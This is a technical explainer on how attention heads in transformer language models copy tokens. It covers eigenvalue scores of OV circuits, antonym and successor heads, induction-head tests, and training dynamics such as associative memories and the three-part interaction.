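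In the second matrix, the diagonal and the trace are both positive, and each token raises its own logit. But it raises the other token's logit by 2 more than its own, which multiplies the odds in favour of the other token by e², or about 7, so the head makes copying less likely. Only the last column of the table shows this clearly, as the eigenvalue score of 0.33 is ambiguous.

The third matrix has a perfect eigenvalue score, even though it adds 1 to both logits no matter which token the head attends to and so leaves the probabilities unchanged.

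Subtracting each column's average from its entries before computing the score removes such constant shifts. The third matrix then becomes zero, and the second one's score falls from 0.33 to −1, which better describes what it does. The first matrix still has a score of 1, so this correction doesn't solve the problem with the eigenvectors. In a real vocabulary, a constant shift is only one of many directions in which a head can write, so the correction will usually matter less than it does here.

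The last matrix swaps the two tokens. Its score of 0 correctly shows that it isn't a copying matrix, but a random matrix would score about 0 as well.

### Antonyms and successors

Some heads in language models behave much like the swap matrix. An antonym head raises the logit of the opposite of the word it attends to, so attending to "hot" raises "cold" and vice versa. One test for such heads takes 54 pairs of opposites, extracts the rows and columns of the OV matrix for those 108 words, and counts how often the highest entry for a word is its antonym. In Pythia-1b, a model with about a billion parameters, the best head gets a little over 60% right. Some of its errors are reasonable, such as giving "soft" instead of "quiet" as the opposite of "loud". Of 13 models with 70 million to 3 billion parameters, 11 appear to contain an antonym head.

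The eigenvalues of the swap matrix suggest how antonym heads might work. The matrix preserves the eigenvector (1, 1), which has eigenvalue 1, and reverses the eigenvector (1, −1), which has eigenvalue −1. For "hot" and "cold", the first represents what the words share, since both describe temperature, and the second represents the difference between them. In nearly all the models, the largest eigenvalues of the antonym heads have negative real parts and almost no imaginary part. This evidence is only suggestive, because attempts to isolate and manipulate the reversed directions gave no clear result.

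A successor head maps a token to the next item in an ordered sequence, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday" or "first" to "second". Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, searched for these heads using eight kinds of ordered tokens, including numbers, months, days and letters. For each token, they checked whether its column in the OV table had a higher entry for the next item than for any other item of the same kind. They called a head a successor head if it passed this test for more than half of the tokens. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

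A perfect successor matrix for the days of the week would send each day to the next and Sunday back to Monday. Its seven eigenvalues are evenly spaced around the unit circle in the complex plane, so they add up to zero. The score is therefore 0, as it is for a swap, although most of these eigenvalues are complex and a swap's are real. For a sequence that doesn't wrap around, such as the letters from A to Z, the matrix has no nonzero eigenvalues, so the score is undefined. The score can therefore help to find copying, but it is nearly useless for identifying what a head does when it isn't copying.

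Gould and colleagues also found that the token representations a successor head reads split roughly into two parts, one for the token's place in a sequence and one for which sequence it belongs to. They could build a third token's representation by adding the place part of one token to the sequence part of another. For example, combining the place of the Roman numeral III with the sequence of "January" gave "March". A successor head can then keep the sequence and advance the place, much as an antonym head keeps the category and reverses the difference. The separation isn't perfect, because the successor head didn't always produce the next item when given representations built this way.

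Attention patterns are a less reliable way to find these heads. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) searched three models for heads that attend strongly to the latest item in a sequence, as the original successor heads do. In OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, the best candidates gave at least 78% of their attention to that item. In Pythia 1B, the top candidate gave it 7% and the token before 91%, even though the model continued sequences about as accurately as the other two.

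### Copying a property instead of a token

Elhage and colleagues weren't sure that any of their tests captured the right concept, partly because some heads copy gender, number and tense instead of individual tokens.

Some heads are hard to classify because they pass tests for copying without singling out the attended token. Suppose the vocabulary is "he", "him", "she" and "her", and attending to any of these words adds 1 to the logits of both words of the same gender and subtracts 1 from the other two. The matrix of these effects has a single nonzero eigenvalue, 4, with eigenvector (1, 1, −1, −1). Its eigenvalue score is 1 and its diagonal entries are all positive, but attending to "he" raises the logit of "him" as much as that of "he".

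This head is a perfect copying head by the eigenvalue score, but it fails the stricter test, which requires a token to raise its own logit more than any other token's. Both results describe the matrix correctly. The eigenvalue score treats any direction that the head preserves as copied, while the stricter test counts only individual tokens. A study of how models repeat a name from earlier in a text needs the stricter test, because a head that raises all female names would not be enough to repeat a particular one.

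Elhage and colleagues used the eigenvalue score for the rest of their paper. They considered it strong evidence, because positive eigenvalues are unlikely by default and the score agreed with their other tests and with manual inspection, but not proof. That seems fair for their one-layer model, where they could check every head against the table. In larger models, people often use the score instead of that check, and a high score then justifies less confidence.

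### Adjusting the embeddings for deeper models

Another problem is that M is computed from bare embeddings, so in deeper models it omits what earlier layers add to a head's input. Omitting the first MLP layer matters especially, because that layer seems to help embed tokens.

Gould and colleagues therefore passed each token's embedding through the first MLP layer before multiplying by the head's weights. They call the result the effective OV circuit:

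M_eff = W_U W_OV MLP_0(W_E)

Although the MLP layer is nonlinear, it processes the columns of W_E one at a time, so its output is a new table with one vector for each token, which replaces W_E. The rest of the calculation is a product of matrices, so M_eff still has rank at most 64 and the shortcut for computing eigenvalues still works. *Copy Suppression* used the same adjustment to show that the matrix for a head in GPT-2 Small has a strongly negative diagonal. For 84.70% of tokens, the token's own logit is among the ten that it lowers most.

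The right adjustment varies between models and must be found by trial and error. For the antonym heads, it had to include both the first attention layer and the first MLP layer. In Llama-3.1 70B, leaving out the MLP layer gave better results. Heads in the first layer need no adjustment because they run before any MLP layer. Even the adjusted table only describes a position with information about a single token. At most positions in real text, the residual stream also contains information about the surrounding words.

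### Looking for copying within groups of tokens

The eigenvalue score and the trace summarize a head's effect on the whole vocabulary, so they can miss a head that copies only one kind of word. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) introduced MAPS, which tests chosen groups of tokens instead. For example, a head that copies names should have a strong diagonal in the part of its OV table that covers names, whatever the rest of the table looks like.

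Each of the 20 relations was a list of token pairs, such as countries and their capitals or adjectives and their comparatives. For copying, each token was paired with itself. One list contained common words, sampled from the 10,000 most frequent, and another contained first names. Each entry had to be a single token, so the number of usable words depended on the tokenizer, ranging from 432 to 450 for common words and from 113 to 134 for names.

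A head's score for a relation is the share of pairs in which the second token is among the k tokens that the first raises most. For the two copying relations, Elhelo and Geva set k to 1 in most models, so a token had to raise itself more than it raised any other token in the vocabulary. They counted a head as implementing a relation if its score was at least 15%. They also counted heads that lower the attended token most.

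| Model | Heads that copy common words | Heads that copy names | Heads that suppress common words | Heads that suppress names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 35 | 71 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-2 | 15 | 25 | 7 | 9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11 | 27 | 5 | 9 |
| Pythia 12B | 9 | 23 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 1 | 14 | 2 | 8 |

In all six models, more heads copy names than copy common words. In Llama-3.1 70B, the ratio is 14 to 1. That model's best name-copying head succeeds on 83% of the names, while its best general copying head succeeds on only 22% of the common words. Copying in this model is largely specialized, so averaging over the vocabulary could easily hide it.

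These counts come from a stricter test than the one that found 10 of 12 heads in the one-layer model, so the much smaller proportions (GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads) are not directly comparable. If a head raises the logit of a capitalized variant most and that of the attended token second most, the boost to the attended token adds to the head's eigenvalue score but gets no credit under the stricter rule. This is especially likely in the Llama-3.1 models, because their vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens includes many near-duplicates. A head that attends to "Hello" in Llama-3.1 may raise the logits of half a dozen spellings of the word, along with "Bonjour" and "Hola". Elhelo and Geva raised k to 3 for these models, which may not have been enough.

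Because a threshold of 15% sounds low, it was tested on random matrices with the same mean and spread as the real weights in each layer. In five of the models, no random matrix passed for any relation. In GPT-2 XL, 5 of 1,200 random matrices passed for at least one relation, compared with 250 of the trained heads.

They then compared the scores with the heads' behaviour when the model runs. They gave the models short prompts such as "This is a document about" followed by a word from the list, and checked which tokens each head promoted at that word. In Llama-3.1 8B, the scores from the weights correlated with this behaviour at 0.95 for names and 0.73 for common words. In Pythia 12B, the correlations were lower, at 0.57 and 0.60, but they rose to 0.86 and 0.89 when the researchers forced each head to attend only to the word itself. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from where the heads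 attend, which the OV table doesn't measure.

In another test, Elhelo and Geva removed up to 150 of the highest-scoring heads from the last position of the prompt. In Pythia 12B, accuracy on a name-copying task fell from 100% to 24%, while removing the same number of random heads had no effect. Accuracy on unrelated tasks stayed at about 90%, so the loss was specific to copying names. For common words, accuracy fell only to 68%. The model must have other ways to copy these words, perhaps through heads that strongly raise the right token's probability without ranking it first.

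MAPS also recovered the name mover heads that earlier researchers had found in GPT-2 Small by studying one type of sentence. It identified 25 more heads in the model with similar functions, which might be active in other kinds of text. All of the previously known heads also implement other relations, so "name mover" describes only one of their functions.

The method requires choosing the groups in advance, and it covers only operations that can be written as pairs of single tokens. It also finds fewer heads in the early layers, probably because those layers produce information for later layers and have little direct effect on the logits.

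### Hunting for a copying head

One search for copying heads started from the eigenvalue scores of a small transformer trained on the writings of Nietzsche. The model predicts one character at a time and has six layers with four heads each. The highest score, 0.615, belongs to a head in the last layer, and the next highest is 0.35. Only the first head looks like a clear copying head, but both scores are far above what chance would produce, so the random baseline doesn't justify a cutoff between them.

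The score doesn't show which characters the head copies. The eigenvectors are little help, because each one mixes all the characters, and those with long embedding or unembedding vectors dominate the mixture. Each diagonal entry belongs to one character, so dividing it by the lengths of that character's embedding and unembedding vectors removes the effect of length. After this correction, the quotation mark had the highest value, 0.594.

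This suggested that the head might track open quotations and help to close them, but its attention pattern was evidence against this. On a handful of test sentences, the head mostly attended to characters that had followed earlier occurrences of the current character, as an induction head does, whether or not there were any quotation marks.

The entries for brackets looked even more promising. Attending to an opening bracket raised the logit of a closing one by 0.556, and attending to a closing bracket lowered the logits of both kinds. A head with these OV weights could close brackets correctly if it attended to the ones that were still open. But the QK circuit made this head attend to the most recent bracket, even if that bracket was already matched, so the pattern in the OV weights has little use.

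*Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) tested a similar search more systematically. The language model Claude received only the weights of small models and had to work out what their heads did. It computed the eigenvalues of the QK and OV products in every run, without any hint in the prompt. In a model trained on Python code, exactly one head met the study's threshold for copying when the model was run. Claude named that head in all five attempts, but across those attempts it also named three others that did not meet the threshold.

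## Behavioural tests and the two-layer induction head

In deep models with MLP layers, a head's weights alone are hard to interpret. Olsson and colleagues wanted to compare 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, so they defined induction heads by what the heads do when the model runs.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defines an induction head by two behaviours on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The first is prefix matching, in which the head attends to the token that would come next if the repetition continued. The second is copying, in which the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. Each behaviour has its own score.

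### The copying score

To measure copying, Olsson and colleagues run the model on 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common ones. They multiply the vector that the head adds to the residual stream by the unembedding matrix, skipping the later layers. This gives the head's direct effect on every logit.

They then subtract the average effect, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, and set the remaining negative values to zero. They take the ratio of the attended token's rise to the rise of all the tokens in the sample, and rescale it to run from −1, where the head raises only other tokens, to 1, where it raises only the attended token. The final score is an average over ten sequences.

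For example, suppose a head attends to " lamp", raises " lamp" by 3 and " river" by 1, and lowers the other tokens in the sample. The attended token gets three quarters of the total rise. If a share of 0 maps to −1 and a share of 1 maps to 1, the score is 0.5. (The published formula must differ slightly from this one, because its ratio has a maximum of 0.5 before rescaling, but the two ends of the scale mean the same.)

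If the head lowered " lamp" by 3 instead, the attended token's share would be 0 and the score −1, because the method sets negative values to zero. The score would also be −1 if the head had no effect on " lamp". A head that raised all 25 tokens equally would score about −0.9. A positive score is therefore good evidence of copying, but a negative score doesn't show that a head suppresses the tokens it attends to.

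The sample is also small. Ten sequences of 25 tokens contain at most 250 different tokens, less than 0.4% of these models' 65,536-token vocabulary. They might include very few first names, so the test could miss a head that copies only first names. The eigenvalue score can also miss such a head.

### Why the test repeats random tokens

Elhage and colleagues illustrate induction heads with the attention patterns of a two-layer model on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*. The heads often attend to an earlier copy of the token that comes next, for example within the name "Dursley", which the tokenizer splits into pieces. But one paragraph of a famous book can't show how a head behaves in general.

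A more basic problem with ordinary text is that it may not distinguish a simple copying head from an induction head. A simple copying head attends to earlier tokens that could plausibly follow the current one. If "Harry Potter" occurred earlier and the current token is "Harry", such a head may attend to "Potter" because it has learned that the two words go together. An induction head also attends to "Potter", but it does so because "Potter" followed "Harry" earlier in this text.

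Random tokens can distinguish induction heads from simple copying heads. If a random sequence contains token A followed by token B, a simple copying head is not especially likely to attend from the next A to B, because training did not make B a likely successor to A. A head that consistently attends to B must be using the order of the tokens in the current sequence. Elhage and colleagues repeated a random sequence three times and found that the induction heads still worked, although the text was unlike the model's training data.

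For the prefix-matching score, Olsson and colleagues repeat 25 random tokens four times, with a start token in front, and average the attention that the head gives to the tokens that induction would predict. A head that spread its attention evenly would give each of these positions only about 2%. (A correction in 2022 made the written definition worse, because it now describes the attended token as one that the current token *followed*. In "A B ... A", the head attends to B, which came after A.)

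Because every repeat has the same length, the token to copy is always 24, 49 or 74 positions back. A head that always attended exactly 24 positions back would therefore pass the test without matching any tokens. Using sequences of varying length would rule this out.

The result also depends on how the random tokens are chosen. *Same Fix, Different Weights* tested three small models that predict one character at a time. When all characters were equally likely, no head in the English model or the model trained on romanized Japanese reached the study's threshold of 0.3. When the random characters had the same frequencies as in the training text, one head in each model reached it. A head can therefore fail the test on completely random sequences and still do induction on more familiar input.

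### How two layers find the token to copy

In a one-layer model, an earlier token's attention score can't depend on which token came just before it, so the model has no general way to find the token that followed an earlier A. A second layer solves this because the first layer can move information between positions before the second computes its attention.

Suppose A is at position 5, B is at position 6, and A occurs again at position 20. The two layers then work as follows:

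1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at position 6 attends to position 5. It writes a remapped copy of A's embedding into the residual stream, which now contains both B and the information that A came before it.
2. In the second layer, the induction head computes a key for position 6. Its key weights read the remapped copy of A and largely ignore B.
3. At position 20, the same head computes a query from the current token, A. The query matches the key at position 6, so the head attends there.
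4. The head's value weights read B from position 6, and the OV circuit raises B's logit.

The remapping keeps "this token is A" separate from "the previous token was A". If the previous-token head added A's ordinary embedding at position 6, a query for that embedding would also match position 5, which holds A, and the induction head would copy A as well as B.

Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition, because one head's output helps form another head's keys. In Q-composition the output helps form the queries, and in V-composition it helps form the values.

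The mechanism can also be written as a matrix. If the previous-token head puts all its attention on the previous position, the score that the induction head gives from position n to position j includes the term

t_n^T W t_(j−1), with W = W_E^T W_Q^T W_K W_OV^prev W_E

Here W_Q and W_K belong to the induction head, and W_OV^prev belongs to the previous-token head. The entry of W in row b and column a is the attention score from a current token b to any position just after a. For induction, each token must match itself, so the diagonal entries must be large. W is thus a copying matrix for the QK circuit, although it controls where the head attends rather than what it outputs.

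If token A was followed by token B earlier in the context, an induction head predicts B when A appears again, whatever tokens A and B are. If the current token hasn't occurred before, the head attends to the start token and writes almost nothing. Because an induction head requires an earlier match, it can make a more confident prediction than a head that only attends to plausible successors of the current token.

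Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research and colleagues tested this account in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. They trained their own two-layer attention-only models, replaced the heads' attention scores with idealized versions, and measured how much this recovered of the predictive performance lost by removing the head. For the previous-token heads, attending only to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction heads, attending only to the start token and to exact matches of the current token recovered about 65%, and adding matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10%.

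The simple description therefore fits the previous-token heads almost perfectly but leaves out part of what induction heads do. Longer matches can help because "New York" predicts what follows better than "York" alone. A model can make such matches if another first-layer head carries information from two positions back.

GPT-2 seems to have a second way of doing induction. Olsson and colleagues report evidence that an earlier head attends from the current A to the previous A and copies that token's *position* into the current residual stream. The induction head then moves this position forward by one and attends there, which is Q-composition. The walkthrough *Induction heads—illustrated* explains that such heads seem to form less easily because the model has to move positions and do arithmetic on them. The method also needs position vectors in the residual stream, which some architectures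 don't add. Both mechanisms lead the head to attend to B, so the prefix-matching score doesn't distinguish them.

### The eigenvalue check and a corrected diagram

If this account is right, an induction head's full OV matrix M should copy, and W should match tokens with themselves. Elhage and colleagues tested both predictions with the eigenvalue score and plotted the heads with one score on each axis. All the induction heads lay in the corner where both sets of eigenvalues are almost entirely positive.

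The researchers first chose these heads for their strong K-composition, which W also describes, but they argue that this does not make the result circular. They say strong composition could just as well have produced negative eigenvalues, and that it gave no reason to expect positive ones in the OV circuits either.

The bug in their calculation of the Frobenius norm complicates this reply. They meant to measure K-composition as

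‖W_Q^T W_K W_OV^prev‖ / (‖W_Q^T W_K‖ ‖W_OV^prev‖)

minus the value expected for random matrices, where ‖ ‖ is that norm. In effect, the software moved W_Q^T from the front of the product in the numerator to the end. The result responded very strongly to a previous-token head paired with an induction head and filtered out other kinds of composition.

The original diagram showed significant composition with only one first-layer head, the previous-token head. In the corrected diagram, that head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The model is therefore less simple than it first appeared, but the extra connection fits the evidence that induction heads use longer matches.

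Because of the bug, the researchers selected these heads using a number more closely tied to induction than they realized. But the argument about signs still holds, because reversing the sign of W_Q would make the positive eigenvalues of W negative and leave the faulty norm unchanged. Selecting heads by that norm therefore can't explain why the eigenvalues are positive.

### Tests that use attention alone

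Many studies measure only a head's attention, because that is easier than measuring what the head writes. *How to think step-by-step* studied Llama-2 7B as it reasoned in steps about invented creatures. Given "Rompus is grimpus" in the prompt, a copying step might require the model to continue "Rompus is" with "grimpus". The paper scored each head's importance for such a step by how much attention the last position gave to "grimpus".

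For the other kinds of step, the same study used activation patching, which replaces internal vectors and measures the effect on the output. It also multiplied head outputs by the unembedding matrix to find heads that write the answer. This second method tests what a head writes, but the study didn't make that test part of its definition of a copy head.

A test that measures only attention can give the same score to a head that copies a token and a head that suppresses it, and so classify both as copying heads. Suppose a copying head puts attention 0.6 on " Mary", and the diagonal entry of M for " Mary" is 4. The head adds 2.4 to the logit for " Mary", which would raise a probability of 50% to about 92%. If the sign of every number in W_O is reversed, the attention is still 0.6 because the queries and keys are the same, but the head now subtracts 2.4 from the logit, which would lower a probability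 of 50% to about 8%.

Real models contain heads much like the second one, such as the head in *Copy Suppression*. Olsson and colleagues found a few heads with high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores in their models with more than 16 layers, and called them "anti-copying prefix-search" heads. These heads attend as induction heads do but don't meet the copying part of the definition. The copying score doesn't show whether these heads suppress the attended token or mainly raise other tokens, because of how it treats negative values.

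Heads often attend to the start token when no other token is relevant, so an attention map can show a lot of attention where the head moves almost no information. To correct for this, Elhage and colleagues use value-weighted attention, which multiplies each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position. If the start token gets attention 0.9 and its value vector has length 0.1, the product is 0.09. If " Mary" gets attention 0.1 and its value vector has length 5, the product is 0.5. The weighted map therefore shows a larger contribution from " Mary", although the start token gets nine times as much attention.

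Weighting attention by the length of the value vector doesn't distinguish copying from suppression, because a length has no sign. Reversing the sign of W_O turns a copying head into a suppressing one but changes neither the attention nor the value vectors, so both heads get the same score. Value-weighted scores are also unreliable for comparing different heads, because doubling a head's W_V and halving its W_O doubles every score without changing the head's output.

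Induction heads are still often defined by attention alone. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) cites the 2022 work on induction heads but defines them by attention from the second A to the position after the first, without requiring that the head copy. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces induction heads to the training examples that promote them. Its method worked less well when the researchers replaced their measure of the whole head with a prefix-matching score based only on the QK circuit. They concluded that prefix matching doesn't capture an induction head's copying behaviour.

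The attention part of the definition also varies. The "induction score" in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures attention to the earlier A instead of the B after it. A head with that pattern and a copying OV circuit would repeat A rather than continue the sequence with B. The paper reports that classifying heads by attention to B gives the same label for 86.9% of heads. But only 100 of the 1,088 heads attended to B enough to pass the paper's threshold of 0.15, so the two methods could agree about most of the other heads and still disagree about many of the induction heads.

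### Finding induction heads without running the model

Computing the prefix-matching score requires running the model. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, asked how well the query and key weights alone could predict the score.

The study covers models that use rotary position encoding, or RoPE. This method rotates pairs of numbers in the queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions, so the attention score between two tokens depends on the distance Δ between them. Bento splits the score into a part that ignores distance and a part that changes with it:

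score = x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j + x_i^T P(Δ) x_j, with P(Δ) = W_Q^T (R(Δ) − I) W_K

R(Δ) is the rotation for distance Δ, and I is the identity matrix. ρ is the average of ‖P(Δ)‖² / ‖W_Q^T W_K‖² over distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the context length. If ρ is 0, distance has no effect on the head's attention scores at any of these distances, whatever the text.

An induction head has to find a match whether it is 10 or 1,000 tokens back, so its ρ should be low. RoPE rotates some pairs of numbers much more slowly than others, and a head can keep ρ low by matching tokens mainly through the slow pairs.

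Bento compared ρ with induction scores measured on repeated random sequences:

| Model | Parameters | Rank correlation of ρ with induction score | The ten strongest induction heads all lie in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 135 million | −0.74 | the lowest 14% of ρ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.1 billion | −0.71 | the lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.7 billion | −0.55 | the lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | −0.59 | the lowest 30% |

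In all four models, heads with a lower ρ tend to have higher induction scores, but many heads with a low ρ are not induction heads. Mistral-7B has 1,024 heads, so the lowest 30% contains about 300, including the ten strongest induction heads. Bento concludes that a low ρ is necessary for induction but not sufficient. A low ρ only shows that distance has little effect on the head's attention, and the head might match any kind of content. Whether it finds the token after an earlier A also depends on the output of earlier heads.

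The claim of necessity is based on results from four models rather than a proof, and the bound is loose in Mistral-7B. The measure also uses only the QK circuit, so, like the attention score, it would be the same for a head that copies B and one that suppresses B. It could narrow a search, but researchers would then need to test what each head writes.

### Where weight tests and behavioural tests agree

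Olsson and colleagues found that, in their small attention-only models, the copying score correlates well with the eigenvalue score of M. They also checked the prefix-matching score against the weights. For each head, they computed W with every head in an earlier layer, summed the results with more weight on the earlier heads that attend most to the previous token, and took the trace. The trace also correlates well with the prefix-matching score, but it depends on the example text as well as the weights, because they measured the earlier heads' attention by running the model on that text.

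One would most expect the two kinds of test to agree in these small models, since they have no MLP layers to change the tokens' representations before a head reads them. The correlations support using the behavioural scores in larger models, but they don't show that the tests would still agree there.

The weight test and the copying score can disagree because M describes what a head does when it reads bare embeddings, whereas the copying score uses whatever the residual stream contains during the test. The copying score also depends on where the head attends. Olsson and colleagues forgot to put a start token before the random sequences in their copying test, and they report that this gave anomalously low scores to some heads that match prefixes on real text. A weight test avoids this problem and covers every token in the vocabulary, but it also measures behaviour that the model may never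 use.

The extra heads that Claude named in *Same Fix, Different Weights* may be a case of such disagreement. Claude named them for the English and Python models, but for the model trained on romanized Japanese it named only the head that passed the attention test. The extra heads had attention scores between 0.03 and 0.19, well below the threshold. The study counts them as errors, but its attention test didn't measure what the heads write. Their OV circuits may copy just as well, but the heads may attend elsewhere when the text is random.

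## Training experiments and theory: how copying weights are learned

Attention heads learn to copy during training rather than by design. A transformer's weights start out random, and training changes them only to reduce the error in predicting the next token. Copying reduces that error because tokens often recur within a text. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, report that about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of web text, have appeared earlier in the same 4,000-token context.

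That explains why copying is worth learning, but not how training produces it through many small changes to the weights. *Birth of a Transformer* mostly answers this by treating a weight matrix as a memory that stores pairs of vectors.

### One training step with three tokens

Let e_i be the embedding of token i, which is column i of W_E, and let u_k be the output vector of token k, which is row k of W_U. The entry of M in row k and column i is then u_k^T W_OV e_i.

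Suppose a head attends only to token i and the rest of the model contributes nothing, so that these entries are the logits. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, y. If p_k is the model's current probability for token k, the loss changes with the logit of k at a rate of p_k, or p_k − 1 if k is the correct token. Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. With a step of size η, it adds

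ΔW_OV = η (1 − p_y) u_y e_i^T − η Σ_{k≠y} p_k u_k e_i^T

Each u e^T is an outer product, a matrix whose entries are the products of each number in u with each number in e. Adding u_y e_i^T makes the head write more of y's output vector when it reads i's embedding. If the text repeats the attended token, y = i, and the step makes the head write more of that token's own output vector when it reads the token's embedding.

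Now take a vocabulary of " cat", " dog" and " lamp", and suppose the model has to copy each of them equally often. If W_OV starts at zero, every probability is 1/3, and the average step is

ΔW_OV = (η/9) Σ_i (2 u_i e_i^T − Σ_{k≠i} u_k e_i^T)

Suppose also that the three embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and that the same is true of the output vectors. Each outer product then affects only one entry of M. With η = 9, chosen to give round numbers, M has 2 on the diagonal and −1 everywhere else, which is 3 times the identity matrix with 1 subtracted from every entry. That subtraction doesn't change the probabilities, so M acts like 3 times the identity. Attending to " cat" raises its probability from 33% to 91%.

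*Birth of a Transformer* proves that if the embeddings and output vectors are fixed, gradient descent produces a multiple of the starting matrix plus a weighted sum of outer products, whatever pairs of tokens the task requires. The paper calls such a matrix an associative memory. A copying matrix is the special case that pairs every token with itself.

### When embeddings overlap

Real embeddings are not all at right angles. Suppose the vectors for " cat" and " dog" have a dot product of 0.5, both as embeddings and as output vectors, while " lamp" remains separate. The same training step now has a different effect when the head attends to " cat":

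| | Vectors at right angles | " cat" and " dog" overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Change in logit of " cat" | +2 | +1.5 |
| Change in logit of " dog" | −1 | +0.75 |
| Change in logit of " lamp" | −1 | −1.5 |
| New probability of " cat" | 91% | 66% |

The head still copies " cat", but it also raises the probability of " dog", because part of what it stored for one token applies to the other. Elhage and colleagues saw the same pattern in trained models. The eigenvalue score is 1 in both cases, because all the nonzero eigenvalues of M are positive, even though copying has become much less precise.

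More training can sharpen the distinction. After this step, the model gives " dog" a probability of 31% when the right answer is " cat", so the next step subtracts some of the outer product that links " cat" to " dog". This works as long as the embeddings differ enough, because any W_OV would produce the same output for two tokens with identical embeddings.

*Birth of a Transformer* mostly avoids the problem by using random vectors, which are nearly at right angles in high dimensions. A typical overlap between two random vectors with d numbers is about 1/√d, or 0.09 for the paper's usual d of 128. That causes little interference with a vocabulary of 65. But if a matrix stored 50,000 tokens this way, using random vectors of 768 numbers, the overlaps would add up until a typical off-diagonal entry of M was about 0.3 times as large as a diagonal one, and a few of the 50,000 entries in each column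 would probably exceed the diagonal one. A language model learns its embeddings and can arrange them better than random vectors, so the theory explains the direction of learning more reliably than the final weights.

### Learning what to write before where to look

In the three-token example, we assumed that the head already attends to the right token. At the start of training, attention is spread almost evenly over the context, so the head reads an average of all the embeddings there, but copying can still develop.

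Suppose that every token is equally common, and that a context of 10 tokens contains " cat" once on average, but twice when the next token is " cat". The average embedding of the contexts that precede " cat" then contains 0.1 more of the " cat" embedding than that of a typical context. Over many examples, gradient descent stores this difference by pairing the output vector of " cat" mainly with the embedding of " cat", because no other token is consistently more common in those contexts.

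To test the idea, the researchers generated sequences of 256 characters with the character-pair frequencies of Shakespeare's plays. Within a sequence, each of a few trigger characters was always followed by the same character. The researchers chose these successors anew for every sequence, so a model could only learn them from earlier occurrences. When the triggers were the same in every sequence, an ordinary two-layer transformer predicted over 99% of the successors correctly after each trigger's first occurrence, compared with about 55% for a one-layer model.

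They then froze most of a simplified two-layer model at random values and trained only the induction head's output matrix and the matrices that control attention in each layer. When they also froze the output matrix for the first 300 steps, the attention matrices learned nothing in that time. The output matrix learned the correct pairs even when both attention matrices were frozen, although the model's predictions remained poor. Attending to the right place does not reduce the loss until the head writes something useful, so before then training does not favour one attention pattern over another.

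In a further simplified setting, the paper proves that three gradient steps are enough to build the whole induction mechanism. The first step trains the output matrix, the second the attention of the induction head, and the third the previous-token head, so learning runs from the output back towards the input.

The model was less accurate on unusual successors when it was trained only on successors that are likely in ordinary Shakespeare. Training on successors drawn evenly from all text characters worked well for both kinds, which suggests that a model learns to copy any token only if it has had to copy many kinds. Late in training, the output matrix became a less accurate memory of the ideal pairs as it competed with a feed-forward layer that also influenced the predictions.

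### Three parts that need one another

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, used a different method to separate copying from matching. They gave two-layer attention-only models two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again, whose label the model had to give. The labels changed from one sequence to the next, so the model had to find the matching character and copy the label that followed it.

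During a long plateau, the models chose about equally between the two labels in the sequence because they had not learned which one to use. This gave 50% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing among all five possible labels. Accuracy then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

The plateau resembles copying with evenly spread attention, as in *Birth of a Transformer*. But it does not clearly show that the induction heads learned to copy first, because the first-layer heads also contributed directly to the predictions early in training, though not later.

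To find the cause of the sudden rise, Singh and colleagues "clamped" parts of the computation. From the first training step, they replaced a part's output with the ideal output and let the model learn the rest. They used a model with a single active second-layer head so that other heads could not hide the effect.

When the researchers clamped the previous-token and matching steps, the model learned to copy smoothly, with no plateau. When they clamped copying instead, the loss still had a short plateau and a quick drop. When they clamped only the first layer, which moves information from the previous token, the sudden change took about 75,000 training steps instead of about 200,000. They concluded that three parts interact: the previous-token head, the match between query and key, and the copying done by the value and output weights.

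Parts of a circuit that are easy to learn separately can be slow to learn together. Suppose a circuit's effect is proportional to abc, where each letter is the strength of one part, and the loss is ½(1 − abc)². Gradient descent changes a at a rate of bc(1 − abc). If all three start at 0.1, the rate is about 0.01. If a is 0.1 but b and c are already 1, the rate is 0.9, or 90 times as fast. Training all three together therefore produces a long period of little progress, then rapid improvement once they are large enough to speed up each other's growth.

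This fits with the earlier result that the output matrix can learn first. When attention is spread evenly over the context, the correct token still receives a small share, which gives the copying weights a weak training signal from the start. But the loss cannot fall far until the attention improves.

The copying part can also cause a delay. When Singh and colleagues increased the number of possible labels, the match formed as quickly as before but copying took much longer. Increasing the number of character classes had the opposite effect. They suggest a larger vocabulary could delay induction heads in language models for the same reason, but did not test this on language.

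### When copying by induction appears in language models

Olsson and colleagues measured how much better language models predict the 500th token of a text than the 50th. The difference in loss rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, then stayed there for the rest of training. The rise came after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, which is 1–2% of the way through training for their large models. A difference of 0.4 means that the correct token's probability is typically about one and a half times as high at the later position.

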